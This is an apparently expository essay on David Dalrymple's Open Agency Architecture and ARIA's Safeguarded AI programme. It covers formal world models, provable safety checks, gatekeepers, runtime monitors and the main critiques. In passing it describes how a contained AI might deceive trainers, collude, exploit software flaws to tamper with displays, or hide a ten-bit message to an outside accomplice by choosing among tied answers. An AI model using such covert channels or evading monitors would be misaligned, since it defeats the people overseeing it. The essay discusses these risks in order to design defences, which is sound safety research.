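# Davidad's Open Agency Architecture: the main objections and the replies

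## What did Dalrymple propose, and what has to be true for it to work?

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) is a proposal for getting the benefits of very powerful AI without releasing an unbounded agent into the world. People and AI systems would together write a formal model of how the world behaves. Stakeholders would negotiate what must not happen in it, and an AI would carry out only plans that came with a proof of safety under that model. The proposal's author, David "davidad" Dalrymple, is a software engineer who, according to the *Safeguarded AI* page of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter before joining the agency. He published the proposal in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* and called it an early draft.

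The plan answers a question that Dalrymple had posed shortly before in a post called *AI Neorealism*: how should one build an AI that helps end the acute risk period by ethical means, without adding a catastrophic risk worse than those the world already faces? The acute risk period is the time when some actor could cause a global catastrophe by building or misusing advanced AI. The Berkeley research non-profit MIRI (2017) had already argued that ending this period has to come first, because people will probably make irreversible decisions about the long-term future badly if they are under time pressure.

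This is a deliberately smaller question than how to give an AI good values. Dalrymple said he would not object to the charge that the OAA avoids the central problem of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), if that problem means building a system humanity would happily defer to forever. The OAA was a compromise for a world with little time and not enough theory, and something more ambitious would have to follow later.

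Dalrymple insists on proof because of how he thinks about training. Under the heading *Threat Model*, he notes that many different functions can score equally well on a training objective, and supposes that training will, by bad luck, produce the one with the worst consequences for humanity. If so, good behaviour in tests is little evidence of how the system will behave elsewhere, and you need guarantees that still hold in situations it didn't encounter in training.

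Ending the acute risk period would take a large change in the world, which might come about through a pivotal act or a pivotal process. Arbital's *Pivotal act* entry first defined a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, but by late 2021 researchers used the term for good events that overturn the current strategic situation. Andrew Critch objected to the "act" part, arguing in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that a laboratory that plans to shut down its rivals by force will frighten them into racing. Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposed the alternative of a pivotal process, in which many institutions each bring about part of the change. His example was a worldwide defence system that could disable any hardware running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it alone, but a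 pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed parts of it. The OAA is meant for this kind of process.

### The plan, step by step, for a power grid

Dalrymple's post is dense, and *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (April 2023) is much easier to read. Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie based it on conversations with Dalrymple, who proofread it and wrote much of its annex. Kolly and Segerie proposed smart electricity grids as an early exercise for the method, and Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) also lists grid balancing among the possible first demonstrations. Managing a grid is much less drastic than a pivotal process, such as the "nanobots everywhere" that Kolly and Segerie say stakeholders might consider, but the steps are the same. The figures in the example are illustrative.

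The work starts with a world model, an explicit formal description that people can review and proofs can refer to. AI "modellers" draft it from data and existing science. For the grid, they would describe generators, lines, batteries, weather and demand, and engineers would review the draft much as programmers review each other's code. Some modellers work adversarially, looking for sequences of events that the model permits but that would astonish an expert, such as a substation that keeps delivering power after its transformer has burned out, so that the engineers know what to fix. A version-control system records every edit, who has reviewed it, and which disagreements the experts have agreed to leave unresolved.

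Next, AI "elicitors" help stakeholders write specifications, formal statements of what the system must or must not bring about. Hospitals, factories and households would each say what they need from the grid. Most specifications are prohibitions, because the aim is to avoid disaster, not to capture everything people value, though a few describe the job to be done. Here too, some of the AIs search for problems, in this case outcomes that satisfy every specification but that people would still hate. One example might be a schedule that keeps all the hospitals lit by cutting off one poor district every evening. When the AIs find such an outcome, someone adds a rule against it.

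With the model and the specifications in place, the system can search for a policy, which is a rule, often a neural network, for choosing actions based on the observations so far. The system trains the policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) entirely inside the model, so no real customer loses power during training. A verified simulator repeatedly tests the policy against the worst developments the model allows.

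The next step is model checking, an algorithmic proof that the policy meets a specification in every case the model allows. Which cases it allows depends on how it represents uncertainty. An ordinary probabilistic model takes the current state and an action and returns one probability distribution over what happens next. The OAA's model returns a credal set, a convex set of distributions (any mixture of two members is also a member), for use when nobody can justify picking a single one. Dalrymple calls the approach infra-Bayesian, after a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, though he mostly means credal sets, which other mathematicians had developed under other names.

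Suppose the specification is that the chance of a blackout in a given storm must not exceed 0.15%. Writing C for the credal set and π for the policy, the checker has to establish that

P(blackout under π) ≤ 0.0015 for every P in C.

Suppose the engineers can only narrow the chance that a key line fails to between 1% and 4%. Under a cheap policy with little spare capacity, a line failure causes a blackout one time in twenty, so the blackout risk is between 0.05% and 0.2%. The checker uses the worst case, 0.2%, and rejects the policy, even though the midpoint, a 2.5% chance of line failure, gives a risk of 0.125%, which looks acceptable. A more expensive policy with more reserve, under which a line failure causes a blackout one time in fifty, has a worst case of 0.08% and passes.

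Real grids have far too many cases for arithmetic like this. Dalrymple proposes using "branch and bound", an algorithm that divides the possibilities into regions, computes a bound for each, and divides a region again if its bound is too loose to be conclusive. Powerful AI can suggest where to divide. A bad suggestion wastes computing time but can't lead the algorithm to prove a false statement, so nobody has to trust the AI.

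Several policies will usually pass, because training produces different ones for different weightings of the stakeholders' wishes. One might burn more gas to keep a reserve, and another might ask factories to cut demand at peak hours. A bargaining solver works out how much each stakeholder values each policy and selects a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The stakeholders then get reports on the proposed policy and on what will probably happen without it. They decide whether to deploy it by weighted majority vote, or by another rule that a weighted majority prefers.

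The chosen policy works at a high level and for a limited time. On the grid, it would write specifications for narrow policies rather than move switches itself. One narrow policy might manage a single battery for the next minute. Separate components would turn sensor readings into an estimate of the grid's state. Kolly and Segerie give a week as an example of the top-level policy's term and a minute for the narrow ones. Each agent's reward turns negative if it keeps running past its limit, which amounts to a shutdown timer, though not a shutdown button. If the week goes badly, the operators delete the policy and return to the earlier steps.

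The main idea is this division of labour, and Dalrymple cited MuZero, a game-playing program that plans against a model it has learned, as a precedent. Unlike MuZero, his proposal requires that people understand the model, though not the policy. He hoped the world would be enough like Go, whose rules fit on a page even though the best play is beyond any human. Whatever the modellers learn has to pass through human understanding before it can affect anything, and anything people can't understand is discarded. He also expected the modelling to consolidate existing science more than discover new science, and the superhuman ingenuity to go into the planning.

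The name and many of the broad ideas came from Eric Drexler, although his write-up followed two months after Dalrymple's. *The Open Agency Model* contrasts a unitary agent, which forms goals and plans internally and then acts on them, with an "agency" in which some systems propose plans, others criticise them, people help to choose, and other systems carry out bounded tasks with budgets and deadlines. The systems can be arbitrarily capable, and they are kept in check because no single opaque process does everything. Drexler's version relies on diverse critics and ongoing oversight. Dalrymple added the formal world model and the proofs.

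### Four assumptions

Dalrymple named four assumptions that have to be true for his proposal to work. He thought all of them were quite plausible, at least compared with the assumptions behind other long-term safety plans.

The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that people and AI can build a world model accurate enough, about enough of what matters, to end the acute risk period, and that a group of humans can fully understand this model as people understand existing science. The model is a set of possibilities, and reality only has to lie inside the set or close to it. The model must also take little enough compute to run that a policy can train on it. Dalrymple admitted that this hypothesis was more speculative than the MuZero precedent might suggest, but found it much more plausible than the main alternative he considered, which was training an ordinary end-to-end AI system and then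 extracting its knowledge.

The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis concerns the specifications. It holds that there is a set of features, which people can understand and the model can express, such that keeping them all near zero is feasible and makes human survival very likely. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple compares this to protecting someone's hearing, which you can do by keeping the sound below 80 decibels without knowing anything about music. He hoped to write most of the specifications as rules against crossing boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and its surroundings. Such rules could cover violence and pandemics, but probably not a cure for cancer, because cancer happens inside the boundary and treating it would mean crossing it. Much also depends on how long the rules have to hold, since a short list of prohibitions is much easier to trust for a few weeks than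 for decades. Kolly and Segerie describe Dalrymple as optimistic about specifications that keep people safe for a few weeks, but in his post the founding coalition sets a limit of some decades for the top-level policy.

For the proofs, the plan needs the Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis to be true. Under this hypothesis, it could become feasible to train policies whose behaviour an algorithm can bound with high confidence, with AI speeding up the algorithm's search but not affecting its correctness. The hypothesis also requires this to happen soon enough for the switch to be a strong Pareto improvement for an "implementation-adequate coalition", by which Dalrymple means, roughly, a weighted majority of the people whose decisions about AI matter strategically. They would have to prefer the plan to carrying on as they are.

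The last assumption is the Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis, that it is possible to train agents that perform well within a fixed period and do not lock in their effects beyond it. Dalrymple was "pretty confident" of this.

Dalrymple also wrote that if any of the four failed, people could detect the failure before deployment, and the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is easy to believe for model checking, since nothing runs without a proof. It is less obvious for the world model and the specifications. A proof can succeed against a model that leaves out something important, and that proof will look just like a sound one. Detection would then depend on the human reviewers and on the AIs whose job is to surprise them.

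Kolly and Segerie called the plan "crazy", though they also thought the problem was extremely hard. They listed five criticisms: a high alignment tax (the extra cost, delay or lost usefulness of building AI the safer way), the need for systems very close to artificial general intelligence to do the modelling, the many components that must all work, the reliance on a political bargain instead of a technical solution to alignment, and the limits of reinforcement learning.

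The OAA of 2022 became Safeguarded AI, a £59 million ARIA programme, in 2024. Dalrymple described its central device as a "gatekeeper" that lets another AI's output take effect only with a checked safety guarantee. That guarantee is now relative to a model of the task at hand instead of a model of the whole world. Late in 2025 ARIA redirected the programme towards tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, the new programme director, set out the revised aims in May 2026 in her rewrite of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*.

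## Can the world be modelled and plans proved safe?

A proof in the OAA is a statement about a set of models, and it holds in the real world only if the real world is in that set or close to it. An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of set. Suppose engineers want to approve a week-long plan for running a power grid, and the chance of a city-wide blackout must not exceed 1%. They have three models, which differ in how a new type of battery behaves:

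- In model A the batteries fail independently of each other, and the plan's blackout risk is 0.1%.
- In model B hot weather makes failures more common, and the risk is 0.3%.
- In model C the batteries share a software fault and can all shut down together, and the risk is 2%.

The credal set contains A, B, C and every mixture of them, and no mixture can be riskier than the worst of the three. The checker therefore compares the worst risk, 2%, with the 1% limit and rejects the plan, even though the average of the three risks, 0.8%, would pass.

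Suppose the engineers decide that model C is far-fetched and remove it. The worst case falls to 0.3% and the plan passes, although nothing about the batteries has changed. If the batteries do share the fault, the actual risk is 2%, and a valid proof that it is at most 0.3% gives the engineers false assurance. They could also include too many models in an effort to be safe. If they add a model D in which any schedule has a 5% chance of setting off a cascade of failures, no plan will ever pass.

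"Close to the set" can have an exact meaning too. If some model in the set gets the probability of every event right to within δ, then

real risk ≤ worst risk in the set + δ.

With only A and B in the set, the plan can tolerate a δ of 0.7 percentage points, but small errors can accumulate beyond that. A model that is wrong by one part in a million each minute can be wrong by about 1% after a week (10,080 minutes). This is one reason the plan relies heavily on short time limits.

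A commenter under Dalrymple's 2022 post wrote that a good set of models must include, for every dangerous plan, at least one model in which the danger appears and the plan fails. The set must also keep enough ordinary probability for sensible plans to pass. If people could find such a set, the proofs would be very valuable. Dalrymple argued that model checking would rule out bad behaviour whatever its cause, whether the AI was deceiving its trainers or had learned the wrong goal, because the checker works with the whole network and not only the parts people can interpret.

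*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) extended the idea to a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Much of the later criticism targets that paper, but it applies at least as strongly to the OAA, which must model far more of the world.

### How much does the model have to cover?

Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple expected the world model to be one of humanity's most significant scientific projects, but still cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider. To make this plausible, they noted that people have already built Microsoft Flight Simulator, and suggested that an AI that could program such a game quickly might find it only a bit harder to extract the relevant science from two million papers. A later reviewer of their post found the comparison with the collider very implausible. Dalrymple's more recent description of the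 work also makes the comparison harder to defend. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast interview, he said that many thousands or hundreds of thousands of scientists would audit the model, with AI assistance. At an illustrative salary of £50,000, a hundred thousand scientists would cost £5 billion a year, so one year of auditing on that scale could cost about as much as building the collider.

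How much detail the model needs is also disputed. Kolly and Segerie wrote that it needs to cover only quantum chemistry and the levels above it, because an AI that passed the checks would be too cautious to attempt risky physics experiments. A commenter with years of experience in quantum-chemistry simulation replied that even this is nowhere near possible. Simulating how atomic nuclei move in a cube one nanometre across takes days on hundreds of processor cores, and simulations can't reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor. A superhuman AI might design a nanomachine that relies on some small effect that the usual approximations leave out. The commenter didn't think this ruled out the whole plan, and suggested testing the AI's recipes in secure laboratories. That may be sensible, but it relies on containment instead of the proof the OAA was supposed to provide.

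Dalrymple replied in 2026 that the model is "not a simulator". It can't predict the weather fifteen years ahead, but it might allow a proof that the probability of three hurricanes at once is less than 1%. One technique for such proofs is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers prove that each part of a system behaves well if its neighbours meet certain conditions, then prove that the neighbours meet them. Another is to keep track of energy, since a system can't release more than it contains. A superintelligent AI could produce arguments of this kind that no human could follow, and a program would check them. People would need to understand only the scientific assumptions behind the proofs. Dalrymple thinks this is achievable because the best scientific theories are simple, unlike the best engineering designs, and because physicists have tested those theories at scales far beyond any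 that affect infrastructure.

This is a good answer to the objection that the OAA needs a simulation of every molecule. It fits the original 2022 plan less well, because that plan also called for training the policy inside the model, which requires running the model. Perhaps training could use an inexact simulator that needs less compute, since its errors would only produce bad policies for the checker to reject. The harder problem is getting bounds tight enough to be useful.

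In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do to someone is to simulate all 36 trillion cells in their body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Simulating a whole body would also require data about its initial state, and a scan of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

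Nora Ammann, who now directs the ARIA programme, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that safety requires a bound, not a precise prediction. For example, to show that a virus can't infect people, you could check whether any pair of one viral protein and one protein on the surface of human cells would let the virus in. This is called a sound overapproximation, which means that it may reject harmless things but never accepts a dangerous one. Ammann acknowledges that the check would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. It would still take a great deal of chemistry, because the patch of cell membrane that Ammann wants to model for each pair has a radius of 100 nanometres and would fill more than a hundred thousand of the chemist's one-nanometre cubes. The check would have to use a coarser theory, and somebody would have to prove how large its errors can be.

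Steve Omohundro, who had proposed provably safe DNA synthesis machines with Max Tegmark, narrowed the problem in a comment under Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. This is much more achievable, but it leaves the biological judgement to the board, and the proof doesn't cover that judgement.

Ammann acknowledges that the approach suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not problems that depend on what individual people do. Those limits are reasonable for an engineering programme, but they are a serious concession for the OAA, whose top-level policy was supposed to carry out a pivotal process in a world full of people.

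### Unknown flaws and robot factories

Computers raise the same problem. Another commenter under Kolly and Segerie's post asked about zero-days, which are software flaws that the defenders don't yet know about. To guarantee that your screen really shows which program is running, the model might have to include every zero-day that could let the AI tamper with the screen. All the software and hardware may then need verification, and that alone might cost more than the collider.

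The reply in the thread was that the model doesn't need to know the flaws. During training, the system would reject and penalise any action unless it could show with high confidence that the action didn't exploit one. Showing that an action is very unlikely to exploit a flaw is easier than proving that a computer has none. But this approach requires a very wide set of models, which leads to the other half of the dilemma. The person who replied admitted that nobody knows how much useful work an AI could still do under such a rule. The first commenter thought that no competitive method of this kind was likely soon, and added that proving an AI won't manipulate people is harder than the computer case.

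The reviewer who doubted the collider comparison also found it quite implausible that anyone could use this method to build and run a provably safe robot factory. The reviewer thought a factory was about the least an AI would have to manage to be useful. Dalrymple has since used a factory as an example himself, though so far it is only an example in a conversation. He told The Cognitive Revolution that one could verify that a factory's robots make only protective masks, and not drones. Such a proof would need a model of what the robots can physically do, including when something breaks or someone tampers with them, but not a theory of what masks do to society.

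An incomplete model might still be safe to use if someone notices the omission in time. Ammann proposes a runtime monitor, which compares what is happening with what the model allows and hands control to a more conservative backup system if they diverge. A related design requires proof only that the backup could still recover the situation over the next couple of steps, which is much easier than proving that the advanced AI will always behave well. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, commented that monitoring was an excellent idea but would be pointless if you believed you had a guarantee. That seems too harsh, because the guarantee depends on the model, and it makes sense to keep checking it. But a monitor can help only if there is some warning. In the invented example, it could save the grid if a few of the batteries shut down before the others,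 but not if they all shut down in the same second.

### Would a list of prohibitions be enough?

Dalrymple's comparison with hearing works because people know how noise damages ears and can set the limit with a single number, 80 decibels. There is no such number for human survival. Dalrymple hoped for a formal property, probably made up of many smaller ones, that would limit the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living. He compared this to law, which has reduced harm by formally defining more and more of what is definitely bad. To the objection that people are poor judges of long formal texts, he replied that at least three people have reviewed each of the several billion lines in Google's codebase.

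His best candidates were the rules against crossing boundaries. They probably don't cover cancer, which is a drawback but not a danger in a plan that only aims to prevent catastrophe. Pandemics, which they are meant to cover, are the harder case. A rule against letting a new pathogen into people's bodies is short and easy to write, but applying it requires a very complicated world model. The checker has to determine which actions lead to infection, and this depends on all the biology that was so hard to model.

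Dalrymple specifies in a footnote to his post that, while the AI is building infrastructure on a planetary scale, it would be scored only on the difference its own actions make. Without this exception no policy could pass, because some people will suffer violence and disease whatever the AI does. But the exception complicates the modelling, because the model then has to describe what would happen without the AI as well as with it.

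Rules about persuasion may be the hardest to write. Dickson notes that even a genuine photograph can be misleading out of context, and a commenter asked Ammann what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would look like. Ammann's post contains no specification of manipulation, but it describes a way to limit how much the AI can communicate. The AI would have to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It could then only give that answer or refuse, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information.

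Dalrymple gave the example of designing a mask. The engineers would specify its cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps fifty tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape, until only one design was left, leaving no room for a hidden message. This might work for masks, but it is hard to see how anyone could write tiebreakers for the OAA's top-level policy, which was supposed to set goals for other agents over weeks or decades.

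### What AI-written proofs change

Most successes of formal verification so far have been in software. The engineers who landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the onboard programs fail. Dickson points out that the proof covered the code, not the landing. One analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission to software, so even perfect code would leave about 80% of the risk.

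Ammann is more encouraged by HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, and by seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full formal proof. In her view, HACMS established that formal methods can feasibly eliminate all exploitable bugs. These projects are strong evidence that proofs can protect software against attackers, and securing software would be valuable in itself. But the work took a lot of skilled labour, and a proof about code normally assumes that the hardware works as described.

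Dickson also accused supporters of promising a 0% failure rate. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that this misrepresents *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which allows probabilities in the specification and aims for a numerical bound. Martinez Suñe is right about the paper, and the battery example works the same way. But his reply doesn't answer Dickson's main point that the number describes the model rather than the world.

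Neural networks are also hard to verify. Kolly and Segerie reported fast progress, with the best methods able to verify about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. But in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for the tools to verify usefully. He adds that proofs often treat a computer's rounded arithmetic as exact, so they don't apply to the network that actually runs. Ammann largely agrees about large models but says that nobody needs to verify them, because a large, untrusted AI can produce a design or a small network, and the checker has to verify only that output. This is a good reply for Safeguarded AI, but in the OAA the top-level policy was itself a network that needed a proof, and Kolly and Segerie said it could function "almost like an AGI".

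AI has become much better at finding proofs. Ammann noted that success rates on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year, and AI has since solved much harder problems. This makes the Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis more believable than it was in 2022, at least where the obstacle was finding a proof.

Better proof search doesn't make the premises any truer. An AI could use equations that leave out air resistance to prove that a hammer and a feather dropped from the same height will land together. On Earth they won't, but a proof checker would accept the proof because it only checks whether the conclusion follows from the equations.

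Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proving more than with modelling or specification. Ammann expects it to help with those too, but she doesn't want to automate the modelling completely, because the AI's mistakes or deliberate deception could then enter the model unnoticed. People would therefore still have to audit the model, and faster proofs wouldn't shorten that work. ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to attempt proofs that would otherwise be infeasible. This is a sensible place to start, because programmers can specify what software must do much more exactly than anyone can specify what must not happen to a society.

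### The missing prototypes

In 2022, the commenter who described the ideal credal set told Dalrymple that if the method works at all, it should work on something small, and asked for a toy problem in which the only policies that pass optimise in some new, milder way. According to the commenter, Dalrymple agreed that this should be possible and said it was on his list.

Kolly and Segerie's roadmap included a project called "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", to be followed by a model of a smart grid. The early projects were due in the third quarter of 2023. About two years after the roadmap appeared, one of the two reviewed it and gave the complete lack of prototypes as their main reason for not recommending this kind of agenda to policymakers. They argued that if the game was easy to build, somebody should have built it by then, and if it was hard, people needed to know. A researcher who had studied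 infra-Bayesianism under Vanessa Kosoy for half a year then wrote that they had no idea what "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" could mean, and that Kosoy couldn't guess either. Another commenter suggested that it might mean a gatekeeper tested in a video game. ARIA later asked for small, self-contained prototypes in increasingly advanced environments, such as Atari games.

The theory has taken priority. In June 2025 ARIA planned to have a full specification of the modelling and proof language by September 2026 and a finished implementation about a year later. In his 2026 interview Dalrymple said a thesis of several hundred pages on the mathematics of world modelling would come out that September. He also said there was nothing to try yet on the modelling side, though programmers had started on Kolm, a shared database that checks proofs as people and AI systems build them.

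Proofs do exist for some small working programs. Tesseract Academy's *The gate you can trust* describes a gatekeeper for a system of several agents that blocks all 672 unsafe actions and admits all 504 safe ones, while requiring trust in only 31 lines of code. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a network that learned to add. An automated tool turned what the network had learned into ordinary code, and the researchers proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. But the gatekeeper's world is small enough to check completely, and addition has an exact definition, so in neither case did anyone have to decide whether to leave out a model like C.

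## Could it compete with AI agents and arrive in time?

Even if the modelling and proving worked, people might choose ordinary AI agents over the OAA. Critics claim that a bounded system is less useful than an agent, costs more to build, and will come too late. Being less useful isn't necessarily fatal, because there are jobs in which nobody would trust an agent, but coming too late probably is.

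### How useful would a bounded system be?

Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, had told Drexler he expected that if you split an AI into separate services, either the services would be too weak to matter or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to bring the whole alignment problem with it. Drexler replied in the comments under Dalrymple's post that his approach had never required weak systems. He claimed that, under conditions that are easy to arrange, very capable systems would find it hard to collude against people.

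Dalrymple accepted the second half of the dilemma. In the OAA the powerful intelligence is in the planning step, and a formal specification and a model checker keep it directed at the right goal. The planner can be as ingenious as anyone can make it, which answers the charge of weakness, but safety then depends on the world model and the specification. Soares doubted that the technical hopes would work out, but Kolly and Segerie quote him as saying that Dalrymple was in "the rare position" of having both such hopes and a plan that might be feasible if they did.

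By July 2026 Dalrymple was describing a much tighter restriction. He told The Cognitive Revolution that if the world were really trying to be safe, it would keep superintelligent AI in a sealed computer and give it only problems that have a unique answer. Any freedom in the answer gives the AI some power over the people who use it. Suppose a haulage company asks for the cheapest delivery schedule, and 1,024 schedules tie. By choosing among them, the AI can send a ten-bit message (2¹⁰ = 1,024) to an accomplice outside without making the schedule any worse. Tiebreakers like the ones for the mask would leave only one schedule.

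The restriction rules out many of the tasks that make agents attractive. It is hard to see how anyone could write a specification with exactly one best answer for a legal strategy, a conversation with a patient or a research programme. Dalrymple estimated that tasks with uniquely specifiable answers generate 5 to 12% of GDP, which he called a lot but "way less" than unrestricted AI could offer. He didn't explain how he got the figure, so it is best read as an informed guess.

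GDP may also be the wrong measure for a plan whose purpose is protection. Dalrymple thinks it is lucky that so many well-defined problems lie in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and the manufacture of medicines. A system confined to a tenth of the economy could disappoint commercially and still provide most of the protection. This moves the OAA partway towards the weak half of Soares's dilemma.

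### A 95% safety tax?

In the first programme thesis, which ARIA published in 2024, Dalrymple's target was for guaranteed systems to produce more than 5% of the value that unconstrained AI could, and for the world to need them for less than 15 years before it was safe to release superhuman agents. In a forum discussion of the thesis, one commenter called the 5% figure a "95% safety tax" and doubted that such systems would spread without worldwide enforcement. Another replied that the 5% applied only until the acute risk period ended.

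The total bill therefore depends on how long that takes. If guaranteed systems deliver a fraction f of unconstrained AI's yearly value for T years, society gives up about (1 − f) × T years' worth of that value, ignoring growth and discounting. Applying this to the three estimates in the thesis gives:

| Estimate | Years needed | Share of value kept | Years' worth given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people believed in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 29.1 |
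| What they would believe after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 12.2 |
| What Dalrymple expected to be true | 10 | 20% | 8.0 |

Dalrymple thought nobody would want to cooperate on the terms in the top row, but on either of the others it would be rational to join if you expected the rest to join. Almost all of the difference between the top two rows comes from the shorter wait. If a share of GDP is roughly a share of AI's value, replacing 20% with his later estimate of 5 to 12% raises the last figure only from 8.0 to between 8.8 and 9.5.

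A company would see it differently, because it would immediately lose about nine-tenths of its possible revenue while any rival that refused to take part lost none. The safety tax is therefore a much stronger objection to the idea that the OAA would spread through the market than to the idea that governments might choose it.

Dalrymple argued that in some places a guaranteed system wouldn't compete with an agent at all. Where a mistake could black out a city or ruin a drug trial, the usual alternative is not to use AI. A gatekeeper would open those areas to AI, and he wanted a demonstration in at least one field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. There is some evidence of interest. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, and ARIA reports that the team is now building and testing systems with industrial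 partners. But interest is weaker evidence of demand than customers using the product, and ordinary agents are also becoming more reliable, which makes it easier for businesses to accept them without a proof.

### What would it cost to build?

Delay may be the plan's biggest drawback. Kolly and Segerie wrote that the major labs would have to agree to stop developing larger models for at least a year, or longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing power. The reviewer who doubted the robot factory also doubted that anyone could make this politically acceptable, even if every technical part worked.

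Dalrymple regards building the sealed computer as "the easy part", because competition and espionage already push the labs to protect their models better. He expects the highest of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND to be attainable within a few years, though nobody can reach it with current technology.

Timing is a more serious problem. Kolly and Segerie thought that only AI very close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) could write the world model. They thought this would take more ability than writing papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and that AI could start to improve itself at roughly the point when it could write such papers. Labs would therefore have to hold back just when continuing looked most rewarding. The coalition would have to wait for AI that could write the model, then finish the modelling, training and proofs before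 anyone used similar AI to build something dangerous. The plan could fail quickly if AGI arrived a little early or one major lab refused to wait.

The window would be wider if weaker AI could do the modelling. Dalrymple was unusually hopeful about how much useful work people could get from existing models. The reviewer recalled disagreeing with him about whether AI built before mid-2024 could run a Tesla factory for a year, without people, at more than a tenth of normal productivity. Dalrymple thought this much more plausible than the reviewer did.

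Kolly and Segerie compared the OAA with OpenAI's plan at the time, which was to build AI that would do alignment research and find the solution. They liked that Dalrymple said what the solution was, and joked that OpenAI's automated researchers might come up with his plan. They also thought that his plan, unlike OpenAI's, wouldn't destroy the world through a race if it failed. But they thought an AI that helps with alignment research would be much easier to build than a model of the world, so they concluded that OpenAI's plan might be more realistic.

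That judgement has held up on ability, since AI systems now carry out long research tasks on their own. It leaves open how people would know that an AI's alignment proposal was sound, and Dalrymple wanted a proof checker to settle that kind of question. The OAA can't simply use OpenAI's method either. The sceptical reviewer noted that the OAA offers no safe way to automate safety research, and research is a poor fit for a rule that every problem must have one answer. The more ambitious solution that Dalrymple expected to follow the OAA would have to come mostly from people, or from AI working under some other safeguard.

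### The roadmap and the forecasts

The annex to Kolly and Segerie's post includes a roadmap that assumes everything goes as fast as possible. Segerie reviewed it about two years later. The table shows the original dates alongside that review.

| Stage | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early research projects | Third quarter of 2023 | Mostly not done. Mathematicians were working on the modelling language, and general AI progress had largely taken care of teaching language models to write formal models. |
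| First projects inside AI companies | Fourth quarter of 2023 | Segerie thought the ARIA programme had made this stage irrelevant. |
| Joint commitment by the labs to invest more in the OAA | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | "Almost here", in Segerie's view, because of ARIA's money and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. |
| International consortium to build the OAA | 2029, with planning from 2024 | Dalrymple no longer expects the coordination this needs. |

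Segerie concluded that the project was on track non-technically but behind technically, and that it would probably not be ready in time. Segerie's verdict on the third stage seems too generous. Dalrymple had secured government funding and recruited well-known co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, who became the programme's scientific director. These were impressive achievements, but the roadmap had called the labs' commitment "the critical thing", and public funding doesn't secure that commitment.

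Forecasts of how long the whole project would take differed by decades. In 2022 Dalrymple said it would take 5 to 10 years, or until 2027 to 2032. He recalls that many people found this absurdly short, and that Connor Leahy, the founder of the AI company Conjecture, expected 30 to 60 years, or until 2052 to 2082. In his 2026 interview Dalrymple said that even his own range now looked too late, because the method "would need to have been ready now" to keep anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence.

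He also said that the work was on schedule, with useful modelling tools due at the end of 2027. Both statements can be true, because the OAA would still need a world model, negotiated specifications and a trained policy with a proof. A project that has its first usable tools after five years is unlikely to finish the rest in another five, though much more capable AI could shorten the work.

Meanwhile, agents have improved quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026 METR reported that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year. The horizon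 had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

At that rate, while the labs in Kolly and Segerie's coalition paused for a year, a developer outside it could go from agents that do a day's work to agents that do ten days' work. A misjudgement of six months would change the amount of work agents can do by a factor of about three.

These measurements come mostly from software. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, also finds a clear acceleration, but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify. This matters a great deal for the OAA, because AI can practise proving with reliable feedback from a computer that checks the proofs, but nothing gives such feedback on whether a world model has left out something important. AI may therefore become very good at proofs, and at breaking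 into computers, well before people can rely on it for the modelling.

### How ARIA changed course

Safeguarded AI was supposed to test whether systems with guarantees could compete. The machine-learning part of the programme would adapt leading AI models to write world models, find proofs and train controllers. It would then demonstrate, in simulation, a controller that performed better than uncertified ones and coped better with accidents. Another part would use such systems in real organisations. In its call for proposals, ARIA (2025) offered to fund up to five small teams for three and a half months, each to write a full plan for the machine-learning work. One non-profit would then receive £18 million to carry out that work.

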